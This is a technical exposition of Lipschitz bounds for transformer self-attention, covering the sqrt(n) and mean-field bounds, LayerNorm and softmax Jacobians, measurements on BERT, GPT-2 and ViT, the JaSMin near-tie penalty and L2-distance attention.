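A bound proportional to $\sqrt n$ grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, but the true Lipschitz constant stays bounded if $R$ is fixed. Scores lie between $-S$ and $S$, so each attention weight is at most $e^{2S}/n$, and the total attention a token receives is at most $e^{2S}$. In a long enough sequence, the other tokens therefore cannot all put most of their attention weight on a single token.

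Mean-field analysis makes this precise by treating the sequence as a cloud of points with a total mass of 1. Distance between two clouds is the 2-Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one has to move the mass of the first cloud to obtain the second. From computations by Geshkovski and colleagues, Castin and colleagues obtain a bound with no $n$ in it,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\|W_V\|_2\,(1+3S)\,e^{2S},$$

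and Vuckovic and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of the same type. At $S=1$ it is about 30, and it beats the $\sqrt n$ bound from 59 tokens on. At $S=768$ it is about $10^{670}$, and a sequence would need more than $10^{1300}$ tokens before it became the better of the two.

For finite sequences, substituting the bound $e^{2S}$ on total attention into the value and key terms halves the exponent, giving $\|W_V\|_2\,[(1+S)e^{S}+S]$. This bound cannot be improved much, because Castin and colleagues found inputs with a local Lipschitz constant of about $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$ at lengths near $e^{2\gamma R^2}$. These inputs have one token at one point and all the others at a second point. If the most negative eigenvalue of $A$ equals the spectral norm of $A$ in magnitude, then $\gamma R^2=S$, and the two expressions differ by a factor of about 2.

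A bound that holds at every sequence length has theoretical uses even when it is extremely large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* uses the mean-field version of a transformer to prove that a prompt can supply only a limited amount of new information, however long it is.

The opposite limit keeps the number of tokens fixed and lets their size grow. Castin and colleagues multiply every token in a sequence by $R$. The scores grow with $R^2$, so the softmax moves nearly all of each query's weight to its highest-scoring token. The remaining weight shrinks exponentially, faster than the factor $R^2$ in the key and query terms grows, so only the value term remains. As $R$ grows, the local constant therefore approaches a limit of at most $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt n$.

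In the example with 99 tokens and one lone token, doubling the length of every token raises the lone token's score from 4.6 to 18.4. Nearly all the weight then goes to that token, and the local Lipschitz constant falls from about 3,800 to about 10.

The limit fails for sequences in which some query has a tie for its highest score. Castin and colleagues attribute such ties to repeated tokens or to a token with $Ax_i=0$. Two different tokens can also tie for the same query, but the set of such sequences also has zero volume, so the theorem still holds. The $R$ needed to approach the limit depends on the gap between the two highest scores, and at any fixed radius, near-ties occupy a region of positive volume. Castin and colleagues describe the large-$R$ regime as an oversimplified model of attention because the rows of real attention matrices usually have more than one significant weight.

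### Causal masks

The mask used in text generation removes some attention weights, but every step in deriving the upper bound still holds. For masked attention, Castin and colleagues state the bound with $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$. The worst-case growth is still $\sqrt n$, and it occurs, for instance, when all later tokens attend to the first one, which the mask leaves visible to every token.

Masking complicates the mean-field argument because a mask depends on order and a cloud of points has none. The paper's solution is to give every point an extra coordinate between 0 and 1 for its position in the sequence, and to measure distance by moving mass only between points with the same position. With this distance, masked attention satisfies the same exponential bound. The large-radius result also holds, again except on a set of zero volume.

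### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

These bounds concern the worst input of a given size. In 2024, Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants on real text, taken from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. They used BERT and GPT-2, which both have 12 attention layers with 12 heads each. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, they cut ten non-overlapping passages, ran the model on each, and recorded the vectors entering a chosen attention layer. They then computed the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian at those vectors.

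In BERT, with and without a mask, and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$. At this rate, going from 2 tokens to 100 would multiply the constant by 2.7, compared with 7.1 at the worst-case rate. BERT adds biases to its queries and keys, but these don't change how the upper bound grows with $n$, because the query bias only increases the maximum norm of a query.

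They also tried to find worse inputs. Gradient ascent on the local constant worked poorly because there are many local optima, so they built inputs by hand from the eigenvectors of one head, following the pattern in their lower bound. On these inputs the constant grew like $\sqrt n$. For the two BERT models, the constructed token vectors were about as long as real ones, but for the random GPT-2 they had length 100, against 27.7 for real tokens, and shorter vectors gave slower growth. The BERT results are therefore better evidence that vectors of realistic size can reach the worst-case rate, although nobody has shown that any text produces those vectors.

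The exception was pretrained GPT-2, whose local constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$ on ordinary text. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed as $n$ grows, because in this model $R$ and $n$ changed together. Castin and colleagues trace the faster growth to the learned position vectors, which make the average token norm after LayerNorm depend on the length of the passage. LayerNorm allows this because its gains differ between entries, so tokens on the same ellipsoid can have different norms.

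### Measurements on newer models

A hundred tokens is a short input today, and both models date from before 2020. No published experiment seems to have repeated the length measurement on a current language model. Luo and colleagues' 2026 review still gives $\sqrt n$ as the tighter of the known bounds for a bounded region.

The closest newer work on the attention layer itself is *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*. It computes the Jacobian norm for every head and layer of ViT-L, a large vision transformer, on 5,000 images, and compares it with several upper bounds. The bound of Castin and colleagues is clearly looser than one that uses the actual attention weights. However, every image has 196 tokens, so the experiment does not measure how sensitivity grows with sequence length.

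*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) varies the length from 16 to 512 tokens in Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and LLaMA-3 models with 1 to 8 billion. But it estimates a co-Lipschitz constant, which measures how little a network separates two different inputs. This constant tended to fall with length for the pairs hardest to separate. A network can move some pairs closer together while moving others far apart, so the Lipschitz constant could still rise as the co-Lipschitz constant falls. The evidence for the $n^{1/4}$ rate therefore still comes from two old models and short passages, and extending it to a context of 100,000 tokens would be a guess.

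### A zero query after normalization

RMSNorm with unit gains scales every token to length $\sqrt d$, so no token can be zero, as one is in the unboundedness proof. But a token of that length can still have a zero query.

A head's query matrix maps each token from $d$ dimensions to $k$. If $k<d$, the matrix has a null space of at least $d-k$ dimensions, which it sends to zero. In BERT, where $d=768$ and $k=64$, this is at least 704 dimensions per head. Any token in the null space has a score of zero with every other token, and it can be scaled to the length RMSNorm requires. With LayerNorm, the token must also be compatible with the learned shift. Such a token exists unless the shift or the query bias produces a query too large for the rest of the token to cancel.

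Suppose such a token is followed by two others, at $\sqrt d\,u$ and $-\sqrt d\,u$, for a unit vector $u$. If $A^\top u$ and $W_Vu$ both have length 1, the first output changes at $2d/3$ times the rate of its own token, or 512 times for $d=768$. Normalization therefore bounds the sensitivity but still allows it to be large.

An exactly zero query is as unlikely as the other exceptions to the large-radius theorem, but a nearly zero query is more likely. In this example, the slope stays above 300 as long as the first token's component along $A^\top u$ is smaller than $1/\sqrt d$, about 0.036. For a token in a random direction, this component is approximately standard normal, so it falls in that range about 3% of the time. Tokens in trained models don't point in random directions, so the true frequency could be higher or lower.

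The null space also exposes an error in a refinement that Castin and colleagues give in their appendix. It replaces the radius with two quantities that may be much smaller in practice, the largest distance $r$ between two tokens and the largest length $\rho$ of any $Ax_i$:

$$\|J_f(X)\|_2\le\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{(\rho^2r^2+1)\,n+\rho^2r^2}.$$

Under the earlier rule, a score is the query token's first coordinate times the key token's second. For the tokens $(0,0)$, $(0,10)$ and $(0,-10)$, every $Ax_i$ is zero, so $\rho=0$ and the formula gives 3. But moving the first token along its first coordinate changes its output at a rate of 67. The refinement omits $A^\top x_j$, which appears in the query term and is large here. Requiring $\rho$ to also bound the length of every $A^\top x_i$ corrects the refinement.

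### The slope of LayerNorm itself

All of these constants start from tokens that are already normalized, so a guarantee about the whole layer must also include the slope of the normalization step. With $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for the mean and variance of a token's entries, and $\epsilon$ for the small number in the denominator, Kim and colleagues derive the Jacobian

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\Big[\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)-\frac1d\,\gamma\mathbf 1^\top-\frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top}{d\,(\sigma^2+\epsilon)}\Big].$$

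For unit gains and a width of at least 3, the Jacobian of layer normalization has a spectral norm of exactly $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the token's entries. The norm is about 1 when the variance is 1, and it approaches $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ as the entries become nearly equal. For the common choice $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, that limit is about 316.

Kim and colleagues work in the maximum norm and prove a bound of $\epsilon^{-1/2}\max_i|\gamma_i|\,(d^2-2)/d$, which they describe as loose. For $d=768$ and unit gains, the bound is about 243,000. One step of their proof bounds a ratio by $d-2$. Replacing that with $(1+\sqrt d)/2$, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is enough on its own to lower the result to about 5,200. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) uses the larger constant in its analysis. *ROAD* (2026), which bounds the sensitivity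 of a small transformer head, relies on the corresponding facts for RMSNorm, whose output and Jacobian are both bounded when $\epsilon$ is in the denominator.

Without $\epsilon$, the slope of RMSNorm is unbounded near zero. Castin and colleagues overlook this. They define RMSNorm without $\epsilon$ and suggest bounding normalization and attention together by absorbing the gains into the weights and setting $R=1$. This bounds the attention step on the unit sphere but does not account for the slope of the projection onto the sphere.

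*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) does include $\epsilon$ in LayerNorm, and combines LayerNorm's Lipschitz property with the $\sqrt n$ bound on attention to conclude that a whole transformer is Lipschitz. This is correct for bounded tokens, but describing the attention constant as scaling with $\sqrt n$ omits the factor $R^2$. The resulting bound for the whole transformer is also very large, because each normalization multiplies it by $1/\sqrt\epsilon$.

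The worst case of LayerNorm and the worst case of attention can fall on the same input. LayerNorm is steepest at a token whose entries are all equal, and without a shift it maps that token to zero, which gives a zero query. With 99 other tokens split between $\sqrt d\,u$ and $-\sqrt d\,u$ after normalization, and with weights of norm 1 aligned as before, attention contributes a factor of about 760 and LayerNorm a factor of 316. The output then changes about 240,000 times as fast as the token entering LayerNorm.

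LipsFormer, a vision transformer built to be Lipschitz, replaces LayerNorm. The measurements on BERT and GPT-2 begin after the normalization step, so they can't show how close tokens in an ordinary trained model come to zero variance.

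## How sensitivity depends on the sharpness of attention

Attention can be sharp in two senses. A head may have a high score scale, which means that all its scores are multiplied by a large number, so small score differences become large weight differences. Its weights may also be concentrated for a particular input, with nearly all the weight on one token. The scale is the same for every input, but concentration also depends on the scores. Two tokens with equal scores get equal weight even when the scale is very high, and a head with a low scale still puts nearly all its weight on one token if that token's score is far enough ahead.

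A higher scale raises worst-case sensitivity, but concentrated weights usually lower sensitivity at the input where they occur. A head with two tokens shows both effects.

### Two tokens and the margin between them

Suppose a query attends to two tokens with fixed values $v_1$ and $v_2$. Let the score margin $m$ be the first token's score minus the second's, and let $b$ be the score scale. The first token's weight is then the sigmoid of $bm$, and the output moves between the two values as this weight changes:

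$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-bm}},\qquad \text{output}=v_2+s\,(v_1-v_2),\qquad \frac{d\,\text{output}}{dm}=b\,s(1-s)\,(v_1-v_2).$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest at a tie, where it equals 1/4, so the slope is at most $b/4$ times the gap between the values. For a value gap of 1, three scales compare as follows.

| Score scale $b$ | Slope at a tie | Slope at $m=0.5$ | Width of the range where the slope exceeds half its peak | Average slope for $m$ from −1 to 1 |
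|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.235 | 3.5 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.066 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 25 | about $10^{-20}$ | 0.035 | 0.50 |

As the margin goes from very negative to very positive, the output changes by the full value gap, whatever the scale. A higher scale concentrates this change in a narrower range of margins. Raising the scale from 10 to 100 makes the maximum slope ten times larger but hardly changes the average slope between margins of −1 and 1.

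Away from a tie, raising the scale first increases the sensitivity and then lowers it. At $m=0.5$, the slope peaks at 0.45 when the scale is about 3.1. For any nonzero margin, the slope is largest when $b$ is about $1.54/|m|$, where it is about $0.22/|m|$, so a guaranteed minimum margin limits the slope at every scale. Raising the scale increases the slope at margins smaller than $1.54/b$ and reduces it at larger ones.

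As the scale goes to infinity, the head selects the value of the higher-scoring token. The slope of this hard selection is zero everywhere except at a tie, where the output jumps from one value to the other. Because of this discontinuity, hard selection has no finite Lipschitz constant, even on bounded inputs.

The output can have a slope near zero at one input and still change sharply a short distance away. With a scale of 100 and a margin of 0.5, lowering the margin by 0.55 crosses the tie at zero and changes the output by 0.99. With a scale of 1, the slope at the starting point is far higher, but the same move changes the output by only 0.13. A guarantee for all changes up to a given size has to account for any ties those changes can reach.

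If the query moves by $\varepsilon$, the margin changes by the dot product of $\varepsilon$ with the difference between the two keys, so the slope with respect to the query also grows with the distance between the keys. When tokens are single numbers that serve as both keys and values, the gap between the keys equals the gap between the values, and the slope becomes $b\,s(1-s)(x_1-x_2)^2$. This is $b$ times the variance that Kim and colleagues found in the Jacobian, although here the query token is outside the pair.

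### The softmax constant in every norm

With more than two tokens, the softmax Jacobian $J$ takes the place of $s(1-s)$. The October 2025 proof by Nair starts from the fact that the absolute values in each row and column of $J$ sum to at most 1/2, and uses Hölder's inequality to extend this limit to every $p$-norm. For any vector $u$, the inequality gives

$$\Big|\sum_j J_{ij}u_j\Big|^p\le\Big(\sum_j|J_{ij}|\Big)^{p-1}\sum_j|J_{ij}|\,|u_j|^p .$$

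The first factor on the right is at most $(1/2)^{p-1}$. Summing the inequalities over all rows $i$ multiplies each $|u_j|^p$ by the sum of column $j$, which is at most 1/2. Together these give $\|Ju\|_p^p\le(1/2)^p\|u\|_p^p$, and the bound follows by taking the $p$-th root.

A shorter argument works for the Euclidean norm. The quantity $u^\top Ju$ is the variance of the entries of $u$ under the attention weights. Numbers within a range of width $w$ have a variance of at most $w^2/4$. If $u$ has length 1, its entries span at most $\sqrt2$, so the variance is at most 1/2. Reaching 1/2 would require half the weight on each of two tokens and none on the others.

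This agrees with the slope of $b/4$ in the two-token head. One way to raise the margin by a small amount $\delta$ is to raise one score by $\delta/2$ and lower the other by $\delta/2$, which moves the scores a Euclidean distance of $\delta/\sqrt2$. Each weight then moves by $b\delta/4$, so the weights move a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt2\,b\delta/4$, which is $b/2$ times the distance the scores moved.

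In the maximum norm, the softmax reaches this limit of 1/2 whenever one token has exactly half the weight, however the rest is distributed. In the Euclidean norm with more than two tokens, it only approaches 1/2, because the softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. If one token has half the weight and 100 others share the rest equally, the Euclidean norm of the Jacobian is only about 0.25.

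Nair notes that papers using the older constant of 1 often attribute it to a 2017 paper by Gao and Pavel. A 2022 paper claimed 1/4, but a two-way tie shows that this is too small. Replacing 1 with 1/2 halves any bound that multiplies by the softmax constant once. It also proves that the softmax is a contraction at every score scale below 2, rather than only below 1. Nair confirmed the dependence on scale in a simple control task, using a softmax to choose between two actions. At a scale of 4, where the limit is 2, the largest ratio was 1.9996.

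The bound for a whole attention head grows with token length because of the scores and the values, so the sharper constant does not change how it grows.

### A tighter bound from the attention weights

The constant 1/2 covers every possible set of weights, but most sets are far from a two-way tie. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, by Yudin and colleagues, gives a bound that depends on the two largest weights, $p_1\ge p_2$:

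$$\|J\|_2\le g_1=p_1\,(1-p_1+p_2).$$

Two older bounds use only the largest weight. One is $p_1$ itself, and the other is the row-sum bound $2p_1(1-p_1)$.

| Attention weights | $p_1$ | $2p_1(1-p_1)$ | $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| 100 equal weights | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.01 |

In all three rows, $g_1$ equals the true norm, as it does whenever the weights other than the largest are equal. The norm is small both when one token dominates and when many tokens share the weight.

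The proof considers the vector $u$ that $J$ stretches most. It satisfies $Ju=\alpha u$, where $\alpha$ is the norm we want to bound. Written out for each entry, this is

$$p_ju_j-c\,p_j=\alpha u_j,\qquad c=\sum_l p_lu_l .$$

The entries of the left side sum to zero, so the entries of $u$ do too. By a standard result on eigenvalues, $\alpha$ lies between $p_2$ and $p_1$. If we choose the sign of $u$ so that $c\ge0$, the equation implies that $u_1$ is positive and all the other entries are zero or negative. The other entries sum to $-u_1$, and none of their weights exceeds $p_2$, so $c\ge(p_1-p_2)u_1$. Substituting this into the equation for the first entry gives $\alpha=p_1(1-c/u_1)\le g_1$. If the two largest weights are equal, $g_1=p_1$, and the older bound covers this case.

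Yudin and colleagues compared the bounds with the true norm on attention weights from ViT-L. On average, $g_1$ was 3.5% too high and the row-sum bound 85% too high, while $p_1$ was about 21 times the true value.

They then use the softmax Jacobian to bound the whole head. If $J_i$ is the softmax Jacobian for the weights of token $i$, then

$$\|J_f(X)\|_2\le\|W_V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2+2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i\|J_i\|_2\Big).$$

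The first term in the brackets comes from changes in the values, and the second from changes in the queries and keys. The score scale appears in $\|A\|_2$ and the concentration of the weights in $\|J_i\|_2$, so the formula has the same trade-off as the two-token head. Because of the maximum, a single token with nearly tied scores can determine the second term for the whole sequence.

This bound grows faster with sequence length than the $\sqrt n$ bound of Castin and colleagues. If all tokens have length $R$ and lie along the same line, $\|X\|_2^2$ equals $nR^2$, and the bound is proportional to $n$ as long as at least one token stays close to a two-way tie. In the earlier sequence, where 99 tokens each give about half their weight to one token on the opposite side, the softmax norm is about 0.25, so the new bound is about 38,800. The bound $\sqrt n\,(1+2S)$ gives 15,400, and the measured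 amplification was about 3,800.

The new bound does better when tokens point in many directions. For 196 random tokens of width 1,024 whose entries have variance 1, $\|X\|_2^2$ is about 2,100, while $nR^2$ is about 200,000. The second term in the brackets is about $2{,}100\,\|A\|_2$ even with a two-way tie, compared with about $28{,}700\,\|A\|_2$ in the $\sqrt n$ bound.

On ViT-L, the new bound was tighter than the earlier ones for every head and layer. Yudin and colleagues also tested the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B on 100 images, each turned into a sequence of 1,500 tokens. The new bound was again the lowest, but calculating the true norm at this length required too much compute, so the test does not show how close the bound is to the true norm.

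### When every token attends to the same one

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, argue that large scores tend to create large gradients. They consider the part of the output change that comes from changes in the values, which the two-token example held fixed, and bound it by the Frobenius norm of the weight matrix $P$. For $n$ queries and $n$ tokens, this norm is 1 if every query attends uniformly and $\sqrt n$ if every query puts all its weight on one token.

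But the value term grows only when many tokens attend to the same one, so concentrated weights alone don't make it large. If every token attends only to itself, $P$ is the identity matrix. Its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt n$, but its spectral norm is 1, so it amplifies nothing.

An attacker can cause this deliberately. *SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack on vision transformers that uses an image patch to direct all queries' attention to a single token. This concentration removes most of the sensitivity to scores but brings the value term close to its maximum of $\sqrt n$. For 100 tokens this maximum is 10, whereas near-ties between normalized tokens can produce amplification in the thousands.

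### Gradients of the query and key weights

Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, the derivatives of its error with respect to those weights. The query and key matrices affect the output only through the scores, so their gradients have to pass through the softmax Jacobian. Yudin and colleagues bound the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query matrix by

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_Q}\Big\|_2\le\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\,\|W_V\|_2\,\|W_K\|_2\,\|X\|_2^3\,\max_i\|J_i\|_2,$$

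and the bound for the key matrix has $W_Q$ in place of $W_K$. The softmax norm approaches zero as one token takes all the weight, and it is $1/n$ when $n$ tokens share the weight equally. They conclude that query and key gradients may fade at both extremes. The value matrix acts on the average directly, so its gradient does not contain this factor.

The gradients vanish when the attention weights are concentrated. In the two-token head, the derivative of the output with respect to the score scale is $m\,s(1-s)$ times the value gap. At a margin of 0.5 and a value gap of 1, it is 0.12 for a scale of 1 and about $10^{-22}$ for a scale of 100. If the head has selected the wrong token, this input provides almost no gradient to correct its query and key weights. Yudin and colleagues connect this extreme to entropy collapse, in which attention becomes highly concentrated during training and can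 make training unstable.

When attention is uniform, the gradients need not vanish. Each score has little influence because its token has weight $1/n$, but changing the query matrix changes all the scores at once, and their effects can add up. Suppose half of $n$ tokens are at 1 and half at −1, the key and value weights are 1, and the query weight is $w$. The output for a token $x_i$ is then $\tanh(w\,x_i)$. At $w=0$ attention is uniform, and the derivative with respect to $w$ is $x_i$, which is 1 or −1 regardless of $n$.

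The bound is consistent with this because it also contains $\|X\|_2^3$, which is $n^{3/2}$ here. Multiplying by the factor $1/n$ gives a bound of $\sqrt n$, which exactly equals the norm of the derivative over all $n$ outputs. Uniform attention makes the query and key gradients zero only if the keys and values are uncorrelated across the tokens.

Yudin and colleagues support their account with gradient measurements from ViT-L on 1,000 images, which correlate with $g_1$. But they first divide the gradients by $\|X\|_2^3$, the factor that can offset the $1/n$, so the measurements do not show whether the original gradients vanish when attention is uniform.

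### Penalizing near-ties during training

Yudin and colleagues use their bound to design JaSMin, short for Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization, a penalty that pushes attention away from near-ties during training. Its simplest version adds up the penalty over all layers and heads:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{model}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\max_i\log g_1(P_i),$$

where $P_i$ is the row of attention weights for token $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $g_1$ is at most 0.1, the largest weight must be below 0.113 or above 0.887. The penalty therefore favours weights that are either spread widely or concentrated on one token.

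A second version penalizes $\log(g_1/g_k)$, where $g_k=p_k(1-p_k+p_{k+1})$ and $p_k$ is the $k$-th largest attention weight. The ratio approaches its minimum of 1 as the head spreads its weight evenly over more than $k$ tokens. Since $g_k$ is at most $1/k$, keeping the ratio below $\gamma$ keeps the softmax norm below $\gamma/k$. This version doesn't work directly with causal masks, because the first $k-1$ tokens have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to.

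SpecFormer, the method of Hu and colleagues, instead penalizes the squared spectral norms of the query, key and value matrices. This restrains the score scale and the size of the values but ignores how the head distributes its weights. The bound behind it ignores the weights too, and for inputs close to $X$ it is approximately

$$n(n+1)\,\|X\|_F^2\,\big(\|W_V\|_2\|W_Q\|_2\|W_K\|_2+\|W_V\|_2\big).$$

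With 100 tokens, $R^2=768$ and weight matrices of norm 1, the formula gives about 1.6 billion, while the bound of Castin and colleagues is at most 26,600. The formula is also wrong for tokens with very small norms. It approaches zero as the input approaches all zeros, but the head averages the values there and has a local Lipschitz constant of $\|W_V\|_2$.

To compare the two penalties, Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer, on two sets of labelled images, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. They attacked the models with small changes to the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly follows the gradient to increase the model's error, here for four steps. AutoAttack combines several stronger attacks. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. The largest allowed change to a pixel is given as a fraction of its full range.

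| Data and penalty | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, none | 91.05 | 27.47 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-100, SpecFormer on all three matrices | 90.06 | 28.08 | 12.61 | 3.05 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin, simple version | 88.83 | 32.58 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin, $k=10$ | 91.08 | 30.29 | 15.47 | 2.45 |
| Imagenette, none | 98.00 | 45.02 | 15.13 | 6.86 |
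| Imagenette, SpecFormer on queries only | 98.12 | 45.76 | 15.98 | 7.31 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin, $k=30$ | 97.07 | 48.18 | 20.67 | 10.62 |
| Imagenette, JaSMin, $k=70$ | 96.37 | 46.01 | 18.55 | 11.95 |

On CIFAR-100, the simple version of JaSMin gained about 5 points of accuracy against the weaker PGD attack and lost 2.2 points without an attack. The version with $k=10$, which used a penalty ten times weaker, gained 2.8 points under attack and lost none without one. On Imagenette, the version with $k=30$ gained 5.5 points against the stronger PGD attack but lost 0.9 points without an attack. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three training runs, but the Imagenette figures have no measure of variation between runs.

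SpecFormer did much better in its own paper, where Hu and colleagues report that it raised ViT-B's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 14.1% to 27.5% under a two-step PGD attack and from 78.2% to 85.7% without an attack. Yudin and colleagues reproduced its training setup, but their unpenalized model was already 91% accurate without an attack. Part of SpecFormer's original gain may therefore have come from improving a weaker baseline. SpecFormer also did not help consistently when Hu and colleagues trained the models on attacked images. It lowered ViT-B's accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack from 26.1% to 22.8%.

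Yudin and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz constant of almost the whole model at each CIFAR-100 test image. JaSMin lowered this constant considerably, while SpecFormer hardly changed its average. This is evidence that penalizing near-ties reduces sensitivity at ordinary inputs. It doesn't rule out greater sensitivity between those inputs, because the simple version of the loss can fall when a head raises its score scale, which makes its attention change more steeply near ties. A strong enough penalty also interferes with learning. At $k=10$, a penalty a hundred times as strong as the one that worked well led to poor classification and markedly different gradients, although the recommended setting showed no vanishing gradients.

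The gains under AutoAttack are small. On CIFAR-100, the simple version of JaSMin raised accuracy from 2.1% to 3.6%. Four steps of PGD with the same limit on pixel changes left accuracy at 32.6%, so PGD missed most of the changes that could fool the model. Some of JaSMin's gain against PGD may come from gradients that are harder to follow, since concentrated weights pass on very little gradient. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the simple version of JaSMin and SpecFormer both reached 4.38% under AutoAttack, and SpecFormer was one percentage point more accurate without an attack.

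## L2-distance attention and the proof that it is Lipschitz

Penalties such as JaSMin can lower sensitivity near the training inputs, but dot-product attention still has no finite Lipschitz constant. Kim and colleagues changed the score itself. In their L2 attention, a head compares a query with a key by squared distance:

$$s_{ij}=-\frac{\|W_Qx_i-W_Kx_j\|_2^2}{\sqrt k}.$$

A key equal to the query has a score of zero, and every other key has a negative score. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights as before.

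A finite Lipschitz constant also requires two restrictions. The queries and keys must share one weight matrix, so $W_K=W_Q$, and the head must multiply its average by the score matrix $A$ before applying the value matrix:

$$f(X)_i=W_VA\sum_{j=1}^n p_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad A=\frac{W_Q^\top W_Q}{\sqrt k}.$$

L2 attention is dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on long keys. For a query $q$ and a key $\kappa$, the squared distance is $\|q\|^2-2q^\top\kappa+\|\kappa\|^2$. The term $\|q\|^2$ is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. Since the score is the negative of the distance, this leaves $2q^\top\kappa-\|\kappa\|^2$.

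### The three tokens again

The penalty removes the problem that kept dot-product attention from being Lipschitz, which was that a token at zero gave every other token the same attention weight, however far away. Under L2 attention with all projection weights equal to 1, a token at zero gives a token at distance $t$ only $e^{-t^2}$ times the attention weight it gives itself. The distant token's value grows in proportion to $t$, but its attention weight shrinks much faster.

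For the tokens 0, $t$ and $-t$, the slope of the first output in its own token is

$$\frac{1+4t^2e^{-t^2}}{1+2e^{-t^2}}.$$

| $t$ | Weight of the first token on itself | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.42 |
| 1.35 | 0.76 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The slope peaks at about 1.65 and then falls back to 1, whereas the dot-product slope at $t=10$ was 67. At that distance the first token attends almost only to itself, so its output follows its own movement.

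A single distant token has little influence, but many tokens at the same moderate distance can together outweigh the query token, so three tokens are not the worst case. The proof must therefore bound the influence of $n-1$ tokens over all possible placements.

### The Jacobian

Let $B=W_Q/k^{1/4}$, and let $y_j=Bx_j$ be the rescaled query of token $j$. Then $A=B^\top B$, and the score of tokens $i$ and $j$ is $-\|y_i-y_j\|^2$. Let $\bar y_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ be the mean and covariance matrix of the $y_j$ under the attention weights of token $i$.

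Leaving out the value matrix, the output for token $i$ responds to its own token through the block

$$J_{ii}=2B^\top\Sigma_iB+p_{ii}A$$

and to any other token through

$$J_{ij}=2p_{ij}\,B^\top(y_j-\bar y_i)(y_i-y_j)^\top B+p_{ij}A .$$

As with dot-product attention, an output's response to its own token depends on a covariance matrix. The dot-product formula also has a term from the change in the token's score with itself. In L2 attention with tied queries and keys, this score is always zero, so the term disappears.

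The factor $A$ in the output supplies the $B^\top$ on the left of each block, so every distance in the Jacobian also lowers a score. Without $A$, the covariance would involve the original tokens $x_j$, which can differ in ways that do not affect the scores.

### How far the attended tokens can spread

The central step of the proof is Lemma F.2 of Kim and colleagues, which bounds the trace of $\Sigma_i$. The trace is the weighted mean squared distance of the $y_j$ from their weighted mean. It cannot exceed their weighted mean squared distance from $y_i$, because the weighted mean minimizes this quantity.

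Let $r_j=\|y_j-y_i\|^2$. The mean squared distance from $y_i$ is then

$$M=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}r_j\,e^{-r_j}}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-r_j}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is the contribution of token $i$ itself, which lies at distance zero. Differentiating with respect to one squared distance gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial r_j}=\frac{e^{-r_j}\,(1+M-r_j)}{1+\sum_{l\ne i}e^{-r_l}}.$$

Moving a token outwards therefore increases $M$ while $r_j$ is below $1+M$ and decreases it afterwards. At the maximum, which we can call $c$, all the other tokens must lie at the same squared distance, $1+c$. Putting this distance into the formula for $M$ and simplifying gives

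$$c=(n-1)\,e^{-(1+c)},\qquad\text{or}\qquad c\,e^{c+1}=n-1 .$$

For 65 tokens $c$ is about 2.3, and for 1,025 it is about 4.4. With sixteen times as many distant tokens, the spread only roughly doubles, because each distant token has to stay close enough to keep some weight. For any sequence of two or more tokens, $c$ is below $\log n$.

The equation also describes the worst arrangement of tokens. If the query token's own weight is 1, the other tokens' weights sum to $c$. With 65 tokens, the other 64 lie at a squared distance of about 3.3 from the query token and together receive 70% of the attention.

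Kim and colleagues write $c$ as $W_0(n/e)$, where the Lambert $W$ function solves equations of the form $we^w=z$. The exact expression is $W_0((n-1)/e)$, but the difference hardly matters for long sequences.

### From one output to the whole layer

The remaining steps add up the blocks for a single output. The Euclidean norm of that row of blocks is at most

$$2\|B\|_2^2\Big(\|\Sigma_i\|_2+\sum_jp_{ij}\,\|y_j-\bar y_i\|\,\|y_i-y_j\|\Big)+\|A\|_2 .$$

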